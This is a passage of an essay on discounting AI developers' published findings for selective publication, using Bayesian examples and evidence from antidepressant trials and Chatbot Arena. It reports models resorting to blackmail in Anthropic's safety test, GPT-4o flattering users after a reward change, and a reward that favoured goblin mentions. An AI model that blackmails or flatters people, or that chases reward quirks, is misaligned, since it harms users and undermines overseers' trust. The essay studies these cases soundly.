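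Results from other companies' models help somewhat in choosing between the explanations. The Next Web reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail as often as Claude Opus 4. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. A mistake found only in Anthropic's rewards can't explain all of these results. The cause was probably something the companies had in common, such as similar web text, similar post-training methods, or the test itself. The comparison also helped Anthropic's reputation, because it showed that Claude's embarrassing behavior was common across the industry.

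A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to provide something to describe to policymakers (quoted in Willison, 2026). The researcher wanted results "visceral enough to land with people" that would make the risk of misaligned AI feel real to those who had never thought about it.

A team looking for a memorable demonstration will prefer a scenario that often produces dramatic behaviour, so the 96% blackmail rate can be accurate for the scenario tested and still be a poor guide to behaviour in others. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had not seen blackmail of this kind in actual use.

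The remark also suggests that developers may not always want their models to look safe. Anthropic presents itself as the company that takes AI risk seriously, and an alarming result helps it show why the risk deserves attention. A year later, Anthropic explained how it had removed the behaviour, which helped show that it could deal with the risk. These motives are not evidence for or against science fiction as the cause, but they make the public more likely to hear about blackmail than about a fault that was harder to describe or that Anthropic had failed to fix.

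### When OpenAI blamed its own training

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) blamed ChatGPT's sycophancy on the company's own post-training. OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new reward probably favoured such answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had previously kept sycophancy under control.

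OpenAI also admitted to bad judgement. It released the new version even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Its automated tests had looked good, and the users who tried the new version had seemed to like it. None of its pre-release checks tested for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

There is strong evidence that the update as a whole caused the problem. The behaviour changed when OpenAI released the update, and the company dealt with the problem by restoring the previous version, which resembles an ablation of everything in the update. The evidence that the thumbs-up reward in particular caused it is much weaker. OpenAI called its account an "early assessment" and didn't publish a comparison of models trained with and without that reward. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and memory, and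 OpenAI thought each change might have contributed.

OpenAI had less freedom to choose an explanation than Anthropic did. Millions of users could see that the behaviour had followed an update, and science fiction in the training data could hardly explain a change that appeared over a weekend. Outsiders would probably have worked out the cause themselves, so OpenAI's admission deserves less credit than one they could never have checked.

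OpenAI's second explanation also earned it some goodwill from critics. Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, had criticised the first as "relatively thin" and was delighted by the second. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who had also been critical and was glad the company had shared more. But Lowe thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI described the same data as often useful, so its account allowed for continuing to use it.

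OpenAI blamed a reward again in 2026, for a much sillier fault. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures unusually often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after that model's release. Responses in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions. An average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many goblins as an average response in any other style:

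(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

This made the personality an obvious candidate, and OpenAI found a likely mechanism. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* explains that one of the reward signals gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures than to otherwise similar answers that didn't. Later training could have spread the habit to other styles, especially if OpenAI reused the model's answers as training data.

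The comparison of similar answers is better evidence than OpenAI offered about sycophancy, because it isolates what the reward favoured. The company also retired the Nerdy personality in March, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4. But according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, they became more common again in GPT-5.5, which never had that personality. The company says this happened because GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That is reasonable, though a model trained without the faulty reward would be a better test.

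OpenAI had little to lose by explaining the goblins. The habit was harmless and funny, and the company could remove the reward without giving up anything customers valued. Its openness is therefore only weak evidence that a developer would be as open about finding that its most valuable training had taught a model to blackmail people.

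## How far selective publication has distorted other fields

Measuring how far developers' interests have distorted the published record on attribution would mean comparing the findings they published with all the analyses they ran. The disclosure laws in the EU and California don't require developers to list those analyses. In medicine, researchers have sometimes obtained the complete set of results and compared it with the published results. They have documented the difference especially well for antidepressants.

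### Antidepressants in the regulator's files and in the journals

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. It must state in advance how it will measure success, and later submit the results with the raw data. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used these files to check what medical journals had published. It took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and looked for an article about each one.

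The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug beat a placebo on the outcome chosen in advance. It had judged 24 negative and 12 questionable. The journals gave a very different picture:

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

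The 51 articles made it appear that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the true figure was 51%. Eleven of the articles presented an unsuccessful trial as a success by highlighting a result other than the planned main outcome, and nine of those left out the main outcome altogether.

The drugs also looked more effective than they were. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's advantage over placebo in standard deviations, a unit based on how much patients' scores vary. The average advantage was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the published figure was 32% too high. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. Correcting the published average would have meant reducing it by about 24%.

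Missing trials explain only part of this. In the FDA's data, the published trials had an average effect of 0.37, so leaving out the unpublished trials raised the average by about 0.06. The way the articles reported the published trials raised it by another 0.04. Even a reader who knew exactly how many trials were missing would have overestimated the drugs' effect.

Each drug beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials, so the drugs worked, but less well than the journal articles suggested. If companies treated trials of a useless drug in the same way, the journals would contain mostly lucky results and failed trials reinterpreted as successes, so the drug could appear to work too.

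Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles that covered several trials, so some of the 22 may have been published that way. AI developers often publish on their own websites, where no journal editor can reject a dull result. If one of their analyses is missing, the company probably chose not to publish it.

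### What changed when companies had to register trials

Medical journals began requiring public registration of trials in 2005, and a 2007 US law required companies to register many trials and report their results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the 2008 comparison of FDA judgments with journal publications for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of their 30 trials positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 unsuccessful trials, 7 (47%) appeared as unsuccessful. The 2022 paper puts that share at 11% for the older drugs, though the 2008 figures give 8%.

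The average effect was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, so the inflation had fallen from 32% to about 21%. The inflation disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, but those were also the doses that had done best in trials. The researchers think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of it anyway.

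Two drugs accounted for most of the remaining distortion. Journals published both of vilazodone's successful trials and none of its five failed ones, although a later review article called the five "astonishingly unfavorable". For desvenlafaxine, one article pooled two failed trials, departed from the original plan for handling patients who dropped out, and highlighted a significant result. The two newest drugs showed no distortion. An industry-wide average can therefore be badly wrong for a particular product, and a developer's own record, where available, is a better guide to its findings.

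### Research paid for by the manufacturer

Researchers who used the same method on drugs for schizophrenia and anxiety also found selective reporting, though less of it. Few other fields have a regulator with a complete file, so a less direct approach is to compare company-funded studies with studies funded by others. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues combined 75 papers that made this comparison for drugs and medical devices in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), published by Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence.

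They reported risk ratios, which show how many times as common something was in industry-sponsored studies as in the others:

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

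If 60% of independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76% of company studies did. The figure for harms comes from only four papers and is too uncertain to support a conclusion. The last row suggests looking at the numbers before the conclusions as a precaution when reading any company's research.

Industry studies did no worse than others on most of the standard checks of method, and they did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). But a company can get a favorable result from a well-run trial by testing its drug against a weak competitor, or by funding only trials it expects to win. Because these choices can also produce favorable results, the ratios don't show how many results companies withheld. Some of the difference may even be innocent, if companies fund the drugs with the best early evidence.

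A more recent study also links industry funding to results that favour the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. The paper reports this as an odds ratio of 2.9, which corresponds to a risk ratio of only about 1.15. This is smaller than Cochrane's ratio but doesn't contradict it, because companies had also helped to pay for the comparison trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 90% of the trials whose full protocols were available and in 84% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

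Industry sponsorship doesn't always inflate the size of an effect. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* (2014) analysed animal experiments and found smaller effects in the industry-sponsored ones. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies concluded in favour of the statin, compared with 21 of 28 others. The effects may have been smaller because a company needs accurate results from animal experiments to decide whether to pay for human trials. Meta similarly needed accurate results when it tested the pirated books.

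### Twenty-seven versions of a model

Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI models, scores them by public vote. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested many private versions of a model on the site without having to publish all the scores.

Meta privately tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. According to the abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer with 27 private versions then made one model public, and it ranked second. Singh and colleagues discovered the private versions by collecting almost 5,900 comparisons and asking the unnamed models who had trained them. They could do this only because the tests took place on a public website,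 so the same method would not reveal ablations run inside a company.

In a simulation, choosing the best of 20 different versions of a model raised the expected score by about 50 points. A model with a 50-point lead over another would win about 57% of their comparisons. The simulation originally gave 100 points for 20 versions, but LMArena, which operates the site, objected that this number depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the gain at only about 11 points, even after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

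Most of the disagreement is about what to count. A developer that tests many versions can find one that is really better, and can also find one that got lucky with the voters. The 50 points include both. The operators simulated identical versions, so their 11 points are entirely luck. For luck alone, Singh and colleagues use this approximation:

expected gain ≈ σ × √(2 ln N)

Here σ is the standard error of one score and N is the number of versions. With 3,000 votes, σ is 6.34 points, so picking the best of 50 identical versions raises the score by about 18 points. This approximation overestimates the gain, which averages about 14 points if scores are normally distributed. The two sides therefore nearly agree on how much luck alone can raise a score.

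The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers pick their best model. That is a fair defence if customers get the model that was picked, but it is less persuasive to someone comparing a company that had 27 attempts with a company that had only one.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model to LMArena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, but a customer who looked only at the ranking would have thought one copy was better.

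LMArena replied that any developer could test several versions, and that any advantage from luck would fade as new users voted. It promised to mark some scores as provisional until they had 2,000 fresh votes. Willison complained that LMArena's first reply had skipped the most interesting point, that developers could leave their other scores unpublished. LMArena was defending its own leaderboard, and several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which has models on it.

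Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the winner's true score, even when nobody hides any results. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates this effect for 14 AI benchmarks. The correction lowered the top score by more than one percentage point in seven of them, and in 12 the data were not enough to separate the leader from at least one rival. An influence-function search has the same problem on a much larger scale, because it may score hundreds of millions of passages and display the top ten. Some of those ten will be there partly because of errors in their scores.

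But luck is unlikely to produce large false effects when the measurements are precise. Anthropic's filtering ablation lowered the score on hazardous knowledge by 2.9 points, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each score. If the 0.4 is a standard error and the researchers had secretly tried 20 useless filters, the best of them would have appeared to lower the score by about 0.75 points on average. Differences between training runs could add to that, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole 2.9. Anthropic may still have published the most effective of several filters, in which case the result would be real but weak evidence about filters in general.

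### How people interpret silence

Selective publication would do less harm if readers allowed for it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a laboratory game to test whether people do. One player, the sender, knew a quality score and could only reveal it truthfully or stay silent. A second player, the receiver, then judged the quality.

Senders revealed good scores and withheld bad ones, and they stayed silent more often than the theory predicts. In theory, almost every sender should reveal the score, because receivers should assume the worst when a sender stays silent. Many receivers were not sceptical enough. As an invented example, suppose scores from 1 to 5 are equally likely and senders reveal only 4 and 5. The hidden scores then average 2, but a receiver who infers nothing from silence will guess 3, the average of all five scores.

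On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would react, and their predictions were closely related to how much they withheld. So the receivers' trust was part of the reason senders gained by withholding. According to the 2021 abstract, the players who trusted too much were those who had not had repeated feedback. In the 2015 version, Jin and colleagues also found that receivers made better judgements once they knew how often senders had disclosed each score.

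Readers of attribution research rarely find out when they have been too trusting, because most withheld results never become public. The Kadrey lawsuit was an exception, revealing some of Meta's unpublished experiments. Readers also rarely see disclosure rates, which helped the receivers in the game. Turner and colleagues gave doctors something close to those rates.

Silence is harder to interpret outside the laboratory, though. The receivers in the experiment knew that the sender had a score, but a developer that publishes nothing may have no results to publish. Readers have reason to be suspicious of the silence, but they shouldn't assume it hides the worst possible answer.

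### Why the drug figures don't transfer directly

The 24% reduction that corrected the antidepressant literature can't be assumed to fit attribution findings. It depends on how many antidepressant trials failed, how companies reported them and how strong the drugs were, and none of these has a known equivalent in attribution research.

Drug trials also have a protocol. Turner and colleagues could tell when an article highlighted an outcome other than the planned one, because the FDA's file recorded the original plan. Unless an attribution team writes a plan in advance and files it with someone else, an outsider can't tell whether the team intended to use the published measure from the start or chose it after trying others. Without such a plan, developers have more freedom than the drug companies had, and even those companies presented 11 unsuccessful trials as successes.

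The FDA's file also contained results that nobody had wanted to publish. A drug company has to run trials before it can sell a drug, but an AI developer can sell a model without investigating what a particular source contributed. Some attribution findings are therefore missing because nobody looked for them, and later disclosure could not recover them. Statistical tests are a poor substitute for a complete file. Turner and colleagues noted that no existing test could reliably detect selective reporting or rule it out, and the tests need many similar studies, which attribution research does not have.

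A company testing its own antidepressant nearly always wants the drug to work, so a reader knows which way to correct the result. The biggest difference with attribution research is that the result a developer wants depends on whether the paper is about books, safety filters or data recipes. The reader has to work out the direction of the correction for each finding before estimating its size. The biases could partly cancel out in an average over many papers, but that wouldn't make any single paper more reliable.

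Of the remedies medicine has tried, registration is the one developers could most easily copy. Turner and colleagues recommend a format called Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews the question and method and provisionally decides whether to publish before the researchers have any results. More than 300 journals offered it by late 2021, but few major medical journals did. A developer worried about trade secrets could give its plan to an outside evaluator in confidence, and the evaluator could later report how many of the planned analyses the developer had published, without naming any training data sources.

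## Calculating the discount

A reader can calculate a discount for a particular finding from three estimates: how reliable the test was, how many times the developer could have run it, and how willing the developer was to publish each possible result. The estimates will be rough, but writing them down shows which ones matter and lets readers who disagree see where their estimates differ.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule in its odds form:

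odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 and 80% is odds of 4. The probability equals the odds divided by the odds plus one. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

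Suppose a developer hopes to show that removing certain documents makes its model safer, and runs one ablation. Assume the ablation gives a favourable result 80% of the time if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8. After seeing a favourable result, a reader who began at 50% should move to 89%. For a reader who began at 20%, the odds rise from 0.25 to 2, or 67%.

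### When selective publication makes no difference

Now suppose the developer publishes 60% of its favourable results and only 5% of its unfavourable ones. The probability that it obtains and publishes a favourable result is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 if the claim is true, and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 if it is false. The ratio is still 8 because the 60% multiplies both probabilities and cancels. The 5% does not affect the ratio because the reader is looking at a favourable result.

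Readers can give full weight to a finding even from a developer that withholds every bad result, if the developer ran only one analysis and based the decision to publish only on the result it reported.

That may seem too generous, and a well-known statistical correction gives a much lower figure. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, calculate how probable a result is among published results only:

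f(x | θ, published) = p(x) · f(x | θ) / E[p(X) | θ]

Here θ is the true effect, x is the reported result, f(x | θ) is how probable that result is without selection, and p(x) is the chance of publishing it. The denominator is the overall chance that a study of an effect of size θ gets published.

In the example, the developer publishes something 49% of the time if the claim is true (0.48 for favourable results plus 0.01, or 0.2 × 0.05, for unfavourable ones). If the claim is false, it publishes something 10.5% of the time (0.06 plus 0.045, or 0.9 × 0.05). Favourable results therefore make up 98% of what it publishes if the claim is true and 57% if it is false. The likelihood ratio for a published favourable result is only 1.7, which raises a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 63% instead of 89%.

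The gap between 8 and 1.7 comes from the developer publishing anything at all. Publication is 4.7 times as likely if the claim is true (0.49 ÷ 0.105), and 4.7 × 1.7 is about 8. Someone who was wondering about this particular claim before any paper appeared should count both factors, but someone who would have seen a paper whatever happened should count only the 1.7.

In an appendix, Andrews and Kasy derive results for two extreme cases. If every study concerns a different effect, selection doesn't change what a reader should conclude from a published one. If all the studies estimate the same effect and the reader sees one that reached publication, the correction applies. In the second case, the developer has in effect repeated the analysis until it had something to publish.

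The correction is also appropriate for a reader whose starting odds describe published claims. A belief that "about half of published attribution claims hold up" already reflects what companies choose to publish, so treating publication as further evidence for a claim would count it twice.

Most of the paper aims instead to produce estimates and margins of error that are reliable across published studies, whatever the true effect is. When there is only one analysis, a reader using Bayes' rule already allows for inflated estimates by treating a surprisingly large estimate as partly luck, whether or not anyone selected it.

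The correction also requires the publication probabilities. Andrews and Kasy estimate them by comparing original experiments with replications, or by comparing many studies of different precision. For laboratory experiments in economics and psychology, they estimate that statistically significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as other results. Attribution research has too few replications for such an estimate.

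Readers also can't count on spotting selection in the published numbers. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) gives an example in which half of the true effects are negative, and researchers are more likely to report a result if it makes a positive effect more probable. The published statistics look exactly as they would if every effect were positive and everyone reported honestly, even though a third of them come from negative effects.

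### Unseen attempts

A discount is needed when the developer had several chances to get the answer it wanted. If it makes n independent attempts and publishes a favourable one whenever it gets one, the likelihood ratio becomes:

(1 − 0.2ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The 0.2 is the chance that one attempt fails when the claim is true, and the 0.9 is the chance that it fails when the claim is false. With more attempts, a false claim is more and more likely to succeed at least once:

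| Attempts | At least one favourable result if the claim is true | If it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 8.0 | 89% |
| 2 | 96% | 19% | 5.1 | 83% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 41% | 2.4 | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 65% | 1.5 | 61% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 88% | 1.1 | 53% |

The chance of publishing a favourable result still cancels. The discount comes entirely from the extra attempts.

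Selective reporting weakens the evidence from a precise test much less. If the false-positive rate were 0.1% instead of 10%, the best of ten attempts would still have a likelihood ratio of about 100, and the reader would end up 99% confident in the finding. A finding's margin of error is therefore worth checking before its publisher's motives.

The table overstates the discount for most attribution work, because attempts that use the same data tend to succeed or fail together. A crude correction is to assume that all the attempts give the same answer half the time and are independent the other half. For five attempts, this raises the likelihood ratio from 2.4 to 3.5 and the resulting probability from 71% to 78%. For ten, it raises the ratio from 1.5 to 2.4 and the probability from 61% to 71%.

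How closely attempts agree depends on what the developer varies. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 attribution methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used four kinds of information: gradients, the model's internal states, document similarity as measured by a separate model, and shared words. They tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for pairs of methods that used the same kind of information. When the two methods used different kinds, accuracy exceeded 65% only if one used shared words and the other used document similarity.

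A team that tries four versions of a gradient method has made fewer than four independent attempts. Trying one method of each kind comes closer to four. This is only a rough guide, because two methods can rank documents differently and still support the same conclusion. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could use their results to choose a method that supports a desired claim after other methods have failed to.

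### How many attempts to assume

Only attempts at the same claim count toward the discount. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) illustrates this with a woman who takes a pregnancy test and a drug test, both positive, and reports only the pregnancy. Omitting the drug result is no reason to doubt that she is pregnant, but there would be good reason to doubt it if she had taken 100 pregnancy tests and reported the only positive one.

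According to News Controller, a Meta engineer mentioned 100 or more ablations. Most of them presumably tested other things, such as different sources or different proportions of code, though a handful may well have involved books. So 100 would be the wrong number to enter in the formula for a claim about novels.

Scientists with no product to sell also make attempts they don't report. *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured* (2019), an interview study of how researchers analyse data, found that seven of the nine who searched their data for a desired result typically reported only the results they wanted. Four of the five who were testing a hypothesis left out results that weren't statistically significant. The sample is tiny, but the findings suggest it is optimistic to assume that any paper without a preregistered plan reflects only one attempt.

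Readers will rarely learn how many attempts preceded a published result. *Time to adjust* (2020), about replication in psychology, points out that a reader of a significant published result can never know how many failures came before it. *The Waves and the Sigmas* (2016) quotes a principle that researchers should disclose how many analyses they ran, which ones, and how they chose what to report.

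A large amount of supporting evidence is not conclusive either. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) models a sender who chooses which data to show a reader, who cannot tell how much data the sender has seen. The sender's best strategy is roughly to exaggerate, then show a large selection of real data that resembles what honest data would look like if the exaggeration were true. Having more data to choose from makes this easier, so a company that can run experiments cheaply has an advantage over its readers even if it reports only real results.

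A reader who doesn't know how many analyses the developer ran should calculate the discount for several numbers. If the conclusion is much the same for one analysis and for ten, the reader can stop there. If it changes, the reader should report the range or ask the developer how many analyses it ran.

A developer can also leave out relevant evidence. Suppose it ran the published ablation once, then checked the result privately with an independent test that has the same error rates. If the check failed and the developer published anyway, the combined evidence has a likelihood ratio of 8 × (0.2 ÷ 0.9) = 1.8, and the reader should be 64% confident in the finding. If the developer publishes only results that pass the check, the ratio is 8 × 8 = 64, and the reader should be 98% confident. Unpublished work can make a finding more or less credible, so it helps to know whether a company usually checks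 its results before releasing them.

### What to infer from silence

The theory that Jin and colleagues tested in their game, that readers should infer the worst from silence, comes from arguments that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made in 1981. Suppose everyone knows that a developer has measured how much a filter improves safety. The result is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 points, and the developer can withhold it but cannot lie. If readers assumed that a silent developer had an average result of 2, a developer with 3 or 4 would publish. Silent developers would then have 0, 1 or 2, an average of 1, so a developer with 2 would publish as well. That would lower the average to 0.5, so a developer with 1 would also publish. Only a developer with 0 would have no reason to publish, so readers would take silence to mean a result of 0.

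Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails if readers do not know whether a result exists. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer never measured the filter. Readers who see no result should then estimate about 1.6 points, because the developer may have nothing to report. A developer that measured 2 points will still publish, but one that measured 0 or 1 will stay silent and let readers think it may never have measured the filter.

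Robert Verrecchia had already shown in 1983 that the argument also fails when disclosure is costly. A company with a fairly good result will keep it secret if rivals would gain too much from it. In Verrecchia's model, companies still disclose the best results, because disclosure costs the same however good the result is. That may not be true of data recipes, since a rival gains most from learning about the most valuable source. Developers who say nothing about their training data may therefore be withholding very good results as well as bad ones.

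Both complications fit into the odds calculation. Keep the assumptions that the developer publishes 60% of favourable results and 5% of unfavourable ones. If it runs the analysis, readers will see a result 49% of the time if the favourable claim is true and 10.5% of the time if it is false. If there is only a 50% chance that it ran the analysis, those figures halve. Silence then has a probability of 75.5% if the claim is true and 94.75% if it is false, and dividing one by the other gives 0.80. The effect grows as it becomes more likely that the analysis took place:

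| Probability that the developer ran the analysis | Silence multiplies the odds by | Probability of the favourable claim, starting from 50% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 38% |
| 1.0 | 0.57 | 36% |

Even if the reader is certain that the analysis took place, their estimate falls only from 50% to 36%, because this developer also withholds 40% of its favorable results.

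The rates at which a developer publishes good and bad results matter as much as the chance that the analysis exists. A developer that keeps quiet only because of competitors might publish 5% of its results whatever they show. Its silence is equally likely whether the result is good or bad, so it should not change the reader's mind. Silence is most informative when the developer had little reason not to publish a good result, as with the overall error rate of a privacy filter that it already advertises.

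### Findings against interest

Suppose the same developer publishes an unfavourable result from its one ablation. Such a result has a 90% chance of occurring if the claim is false and a 20% chance if it is true, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. A reader who began with 50% confidence in the claim should lower it to 18%. The 5% chance of publishing bad news cancels because it is the same whether the claim is true or false, as the 60% chance was for good news.

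Unseen attempts would make this result stronger. If the developer admits failure only after five independent attempts have all failed, the ratio is 0.9⁵ ÷ 0.2⁵, or about 1,800. Real attempts are correlated, so the true ratio would be smaller. But a company has no reason to keep repeating an analysis until the answer hurts the company, so the reader can treat the single-attempt ratio of 4.5 as a minimum.

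All this depends on identifying the company's interest correctly, which is hard when an alarming result also helps the company, as with Anthropic's blackmail test, or when its interests conflict, as Meta's did over the value of books.

A company may also admit to one failing because the other explanation is worse for it. Suppose a developer blames weak safety training for a problem 70% of the time when that was the cause, and 35% of the time when the cause was a reward it depends on to make its models capable. Its admission then favors weak safety training over the reward as the cause by a likelihood ratio of only 2. The admission is good evidence that the safety training was weak, but much poorer evidence that this weakness caused the problem.

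When an embarrassing result comes out through a lawsuit, lawyers selected it and it served their interest, so the reader should account for the unseen attempts they could choose from.

### Meta and the books

The expert found that one book made no meaningful difference to Llama's scores, which supported Meta's (2025) argument that a licensing market was unlikely to form.

We start with the narrow claim that a single book makes no noticeable difference, and assume it has a 95% probability of being true because one book is a tiny part of the training text. If the expert's test would find no difference 95% of the time when the claim is true and 5% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 19, and a finding of no difference raises the probability to 99.7%. If the expert had made five independent attempts and reported only one that found nothing, the ratio would be 4.4 and the probability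 would still be 98.8%, so Meta's interest hardly matters to this claim.

A publisher wants to know whether books in bulk are worthless for training. If the test had a 95% chance of finding no difference for one book whether or not books in bulk are worthless, that finding has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it provides no evidence to discount.

Meta's internal experiments are more relevant to that question, though the plaintiffs' lawyers could choose among them. Assume that:

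- the reader begins at 50% on the claim that books in bulk noticeably improve Llama;
- Meta ran five independent tests of this, one of which found the "negligible" benefit described in the internal message;
- the lawyers could pick the best of the other four;
- each test had an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement and a 1% chance of showing a false one.

The 1% reflects how far the reported gains exceed the sampling error of the benchmark. The best of four favourable results has a likelihood ratio of 25. The negligible result multiplies the odds by 0.2 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.2. Together they give odds of 5.1 to 1, a probability of 84%. Without the allowance for selection, the probability would have been 94%.

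With a false-positive rate of 10%, the same calculation gives 39%. So the conclusion depends far more on how much scores vary between training runs than on the lawyers' choice of exhibits. Other evidence, including Meta's discussion of spending up to $100 million on licences, makes the higher figure more plausible.

### Anthropic and science fiction

Anthropic's finding needs two calculations, because it contains one claim about science fiction and another about the company's own training.

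The earlier estimate raised the probability that stories about hostile AI were the main source of Claude's blackmail from 50% to 56%, assuming that good stories would help 90% of the time if this claim is true and 70% of the time if it is false. If the team tried two independent sets of stories and reported whichever helped, the likelihood ratio falls from 1.3 to 1.09 (0.99 ÷ 0.91), and the probability rises only to 52%. With five sets, it barely rises above 50%.

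Two attempts may be a fairer assumption than five, because Kutasov and colleagues describe several disappointing experiments. In one, they used an existing scoring model to select good examples of Claude resisting temptation, and it did worse than a method that helped only a little. But the number of attempts makes little practical difference here, because the evidence was weak to begin with.

The other claim is that gaps in safety training, not rewards for capability, caused the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues have a more useful experiment on this claim. They took conversations from the existing safety training, left the users' requests unchanged, and added more varied instructions and descriptions of software tools, which the model never needed. Mixing in these conversations still made the model's behaviour improve slightly but significantly faster on honeypot tests, which tempt a model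 to misbehave.

The improvement from broader safety training is what we would expect if the original training had been too narrow, but broader training might also help correct a fault with another cause. If it would help 80% of the time when gaps in the training were the cause and 50% of the time when capability rewards were, the likelihood ratio is 1.6, which raises a reader's confidence in the gaps explanation from 50% to 62%. The reinforcement learning run that used only safety environments doesn't help distinguish the two explanations if we would expect an improvement under either one.

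The team also reports no comparison of models trained with and without the capability rewards. If there is a 50% chance that Anthropic ran one, and the 60% and 5% publication rates and the error rates from the earlier example still apply, the missing comparison multiplies the odds by 0.80 and lowers the probability from 62% to 56%. A published comparison that cleared the capability rewards would change the probability much more than either adjustment, raising it from 62% to 93% with the same error rates.

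### Common errors

A company's interest in a favourable result can weaken the result as evidence, but cannot turn it into evidence against the claim, as long as the result is at least as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. The likelihood ratio is then never less than 1, so in the table above the probability falls back to 50% after a very large number of attempts, but never below it. A reader who becomes more doubtful because a company has published good news must be reacting to something else, usually the absence of a better test that the company could easily have run. That concern is reasonable, but it belongs in the calculation for silence, with an estimate of how likely it is that the test exists.

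Readers can also discount for the same problem twice. Someone might start at 20% instead of 50% because "the company would say that anyway", then assume five unseen attempts and finish at 38%, when starting at 50% would have given 71%. The starting probability should reflect how plausible the claim was before considering its source. For the same reason, a reader who has counted unseen attempts should not also apply the 24% reduction from the antidepressant trials or Andrews and Kasy's correction.

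A developer's silence is evidence against a favourable claim, but not proof that the claim is false. Suppose a developer certainly ran the analysis, always publishes favourable results and never unfavourable ones. With the error rates used here, its silence would lower the probability of the favourable claim from 50% to 18%. Real developers are much less predictable, so their silence is weaker evidence.

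## Testing a private finding on open data

Outsiders with enough computing power can test many of a developer's claims without seeing its training text, by studying a model whose training text is public. For example, if Claude learned to blackmail people from science fiction, similar stories should have some effect on other models trained on similar web pages.

### From one model to a prediction

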